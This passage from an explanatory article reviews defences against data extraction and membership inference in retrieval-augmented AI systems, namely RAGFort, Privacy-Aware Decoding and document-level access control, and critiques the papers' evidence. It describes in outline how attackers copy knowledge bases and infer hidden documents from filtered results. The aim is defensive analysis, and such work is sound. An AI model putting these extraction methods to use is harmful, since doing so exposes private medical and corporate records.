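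Li and colleagues' broader point that a defence should cover both routes has better support. They simulated successful protection by deleting parts of three knowledge bases, then built substitute systems from what was left, as an attacker would. Deleting both whole topics and details within topics reduced the substitutes' accuracy much more than deleting either alone. The simulation shows how much perfect protection of each kind would help, but it does not test whether a threshold or a summary provides that protection.

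RAGFort replaces both defences. It groups the passages by subject, then trains a new embedding model to place passages from the same group closer together and different groups further apart. A query about one subject is then less likely to retrieve passages about another. When the system writes an answer, a small language model proposes each token, and a larger model replaces the token if the small model is too uncertain or the token would reveal sensitive content.

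Li and colleagues report that, compared with earlier defences, RAGFort more than halved the share of the knowledge base that attackers recovered, while answer quality remained high. Pushing groups apart should hinder an attacker who moves from one subject to its neighbours, but it should do less against one who starts with a list of subjects and asks about each. The design addresses attempts to copy a whole collection, and Li and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on individual records.

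### Adding noise while the model writes

*Privacy-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model picks its words. A language model scores every possible next token before picking one. The paper's method, PAD, scales the vector of scores down if its length exceeds a fixed value C, then adds random noise. It adds very little noise if the model is confident about the next token and more if it is not.

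Capping the length means that changing one retrieved document can move the scores by at most 2C, which allows a privacy calculation. If σₜ is the amount of noise at step t, the privacy loss over the protected steps is at most

loss(α) = Σ 2αC² / σₜ²

where α is a parameter of the accounting method. More noise means less loss. The formula leaves out tokens that the model was confident about. This may be a serious gap, since a model copying a passage is often very sure of the next word. The amount of noise also depends on the private text itself, so the total is not a worst-case guarantee, as the paper acknowledges.

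The experiment included a distance threshold as a rival defence and used 250 attack queries with three retrieved passages each. The table shows how many of those passages the older model Llama2-7B repeated word for word.

| Defence | HealthCareMagic | iCliniq (medical) | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 167 | 173 | 226 |
| Summaries | 140 | 104 | 170 |
| Distance threshold | 130 | 98 | 166 |
| Equal noise for every token | 125 | 95 | 162 |
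| PAD | 120 | 85 | 158 |

The threshold reduced copying by 22% to 43%, and PAD by 28% to 51%. PAD's lead over simple, equal noise was small.

The figures for the threshold are hard to interpret. The paper lists 750 retrieved passages for every defence, including the threshold. If this means the threshold removed none, it cannot explain the drop in copying. If 750 is the number of queries times three, the table does not show how many passages the threshold removed. Another column is supposed to count attack queries that caused a leak, but it reaches 305 for only 250 queries. The ranking of the defences is therefore weak evidence.

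The paper measures quality by perplexity, which often improved when PAD added noise. The researchers attribute this to copied fragments of private text being less predictable than the model's own prose. Perplexity therefore measures how natural the output is, and a natural sentence can still be wrong. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of noise against MEntA, a system correctly reported without noise that a study had found caffeine intake unrelated to a form of infertility, but produced a broken sentence about alcohol once noise was added. The noise lowered the attack's AUC on that collection only from 0.989 to 0.913.

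### Who may see a document at all

Document-level access control gives each user a set of documents they may read and searches only those. Write D_u for the documents that user u may read. The retriever then returns

R(q, u) = { d among the k best matches for q in D_u : s(q, d) ≥ τ }

The hospital employee who asks about a colleague now gets nothing, however well the question matches the record, because the record is not in the employee's D_u. The colleague's doctor can ask the same question and get an answer. No similarity score can distinguish the two cases, since the questions may be identical.

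Access control also stops membership inference for documents outside D_u if the system applies it before ranking. If the system ranks the whole collection and then removes forbidden passages from the top five, a user who gets only four can infer that a forbidden document matched the question. Searching only D_u avoids this because forbidden documents have no effect on the results.

Cohen and colleagues use the term "access control" only for limits on who may add documents. A paper by He and colleagues calls for stronger authorisation at retrieval. It cites a survey of 1,331 custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform that found 3,645 leaked files across 618 of them, including internal bank audit records. Files like these should not be in a public chatbot's knowledge base, so deciding which documents the public may access comes before tuning thresholds.

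Permissions take work to maintain. Each passage has to inherit the permissions of its document, and the index has to change when someone moves to another department. Material that a model writes from several documents is harder to handle. In GraphRAG, for example, the description of a person may combine information from an open document and a restricted one, so the safe rule is to show it only to users who are allowed to read both.

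Access control cannot replace the three limits where every user may read everything. Each subscriber to the pharmacists' service may ask about any of the 10,000 passages, and the company objects only when someone copies them all. On an internal system, the two kinds of control complement each other. If a nurse may read 400 of a hospital's 100,000 records, someone who steals the nurse's password can copy at most those 400, and a rate limit determines how long that takes.
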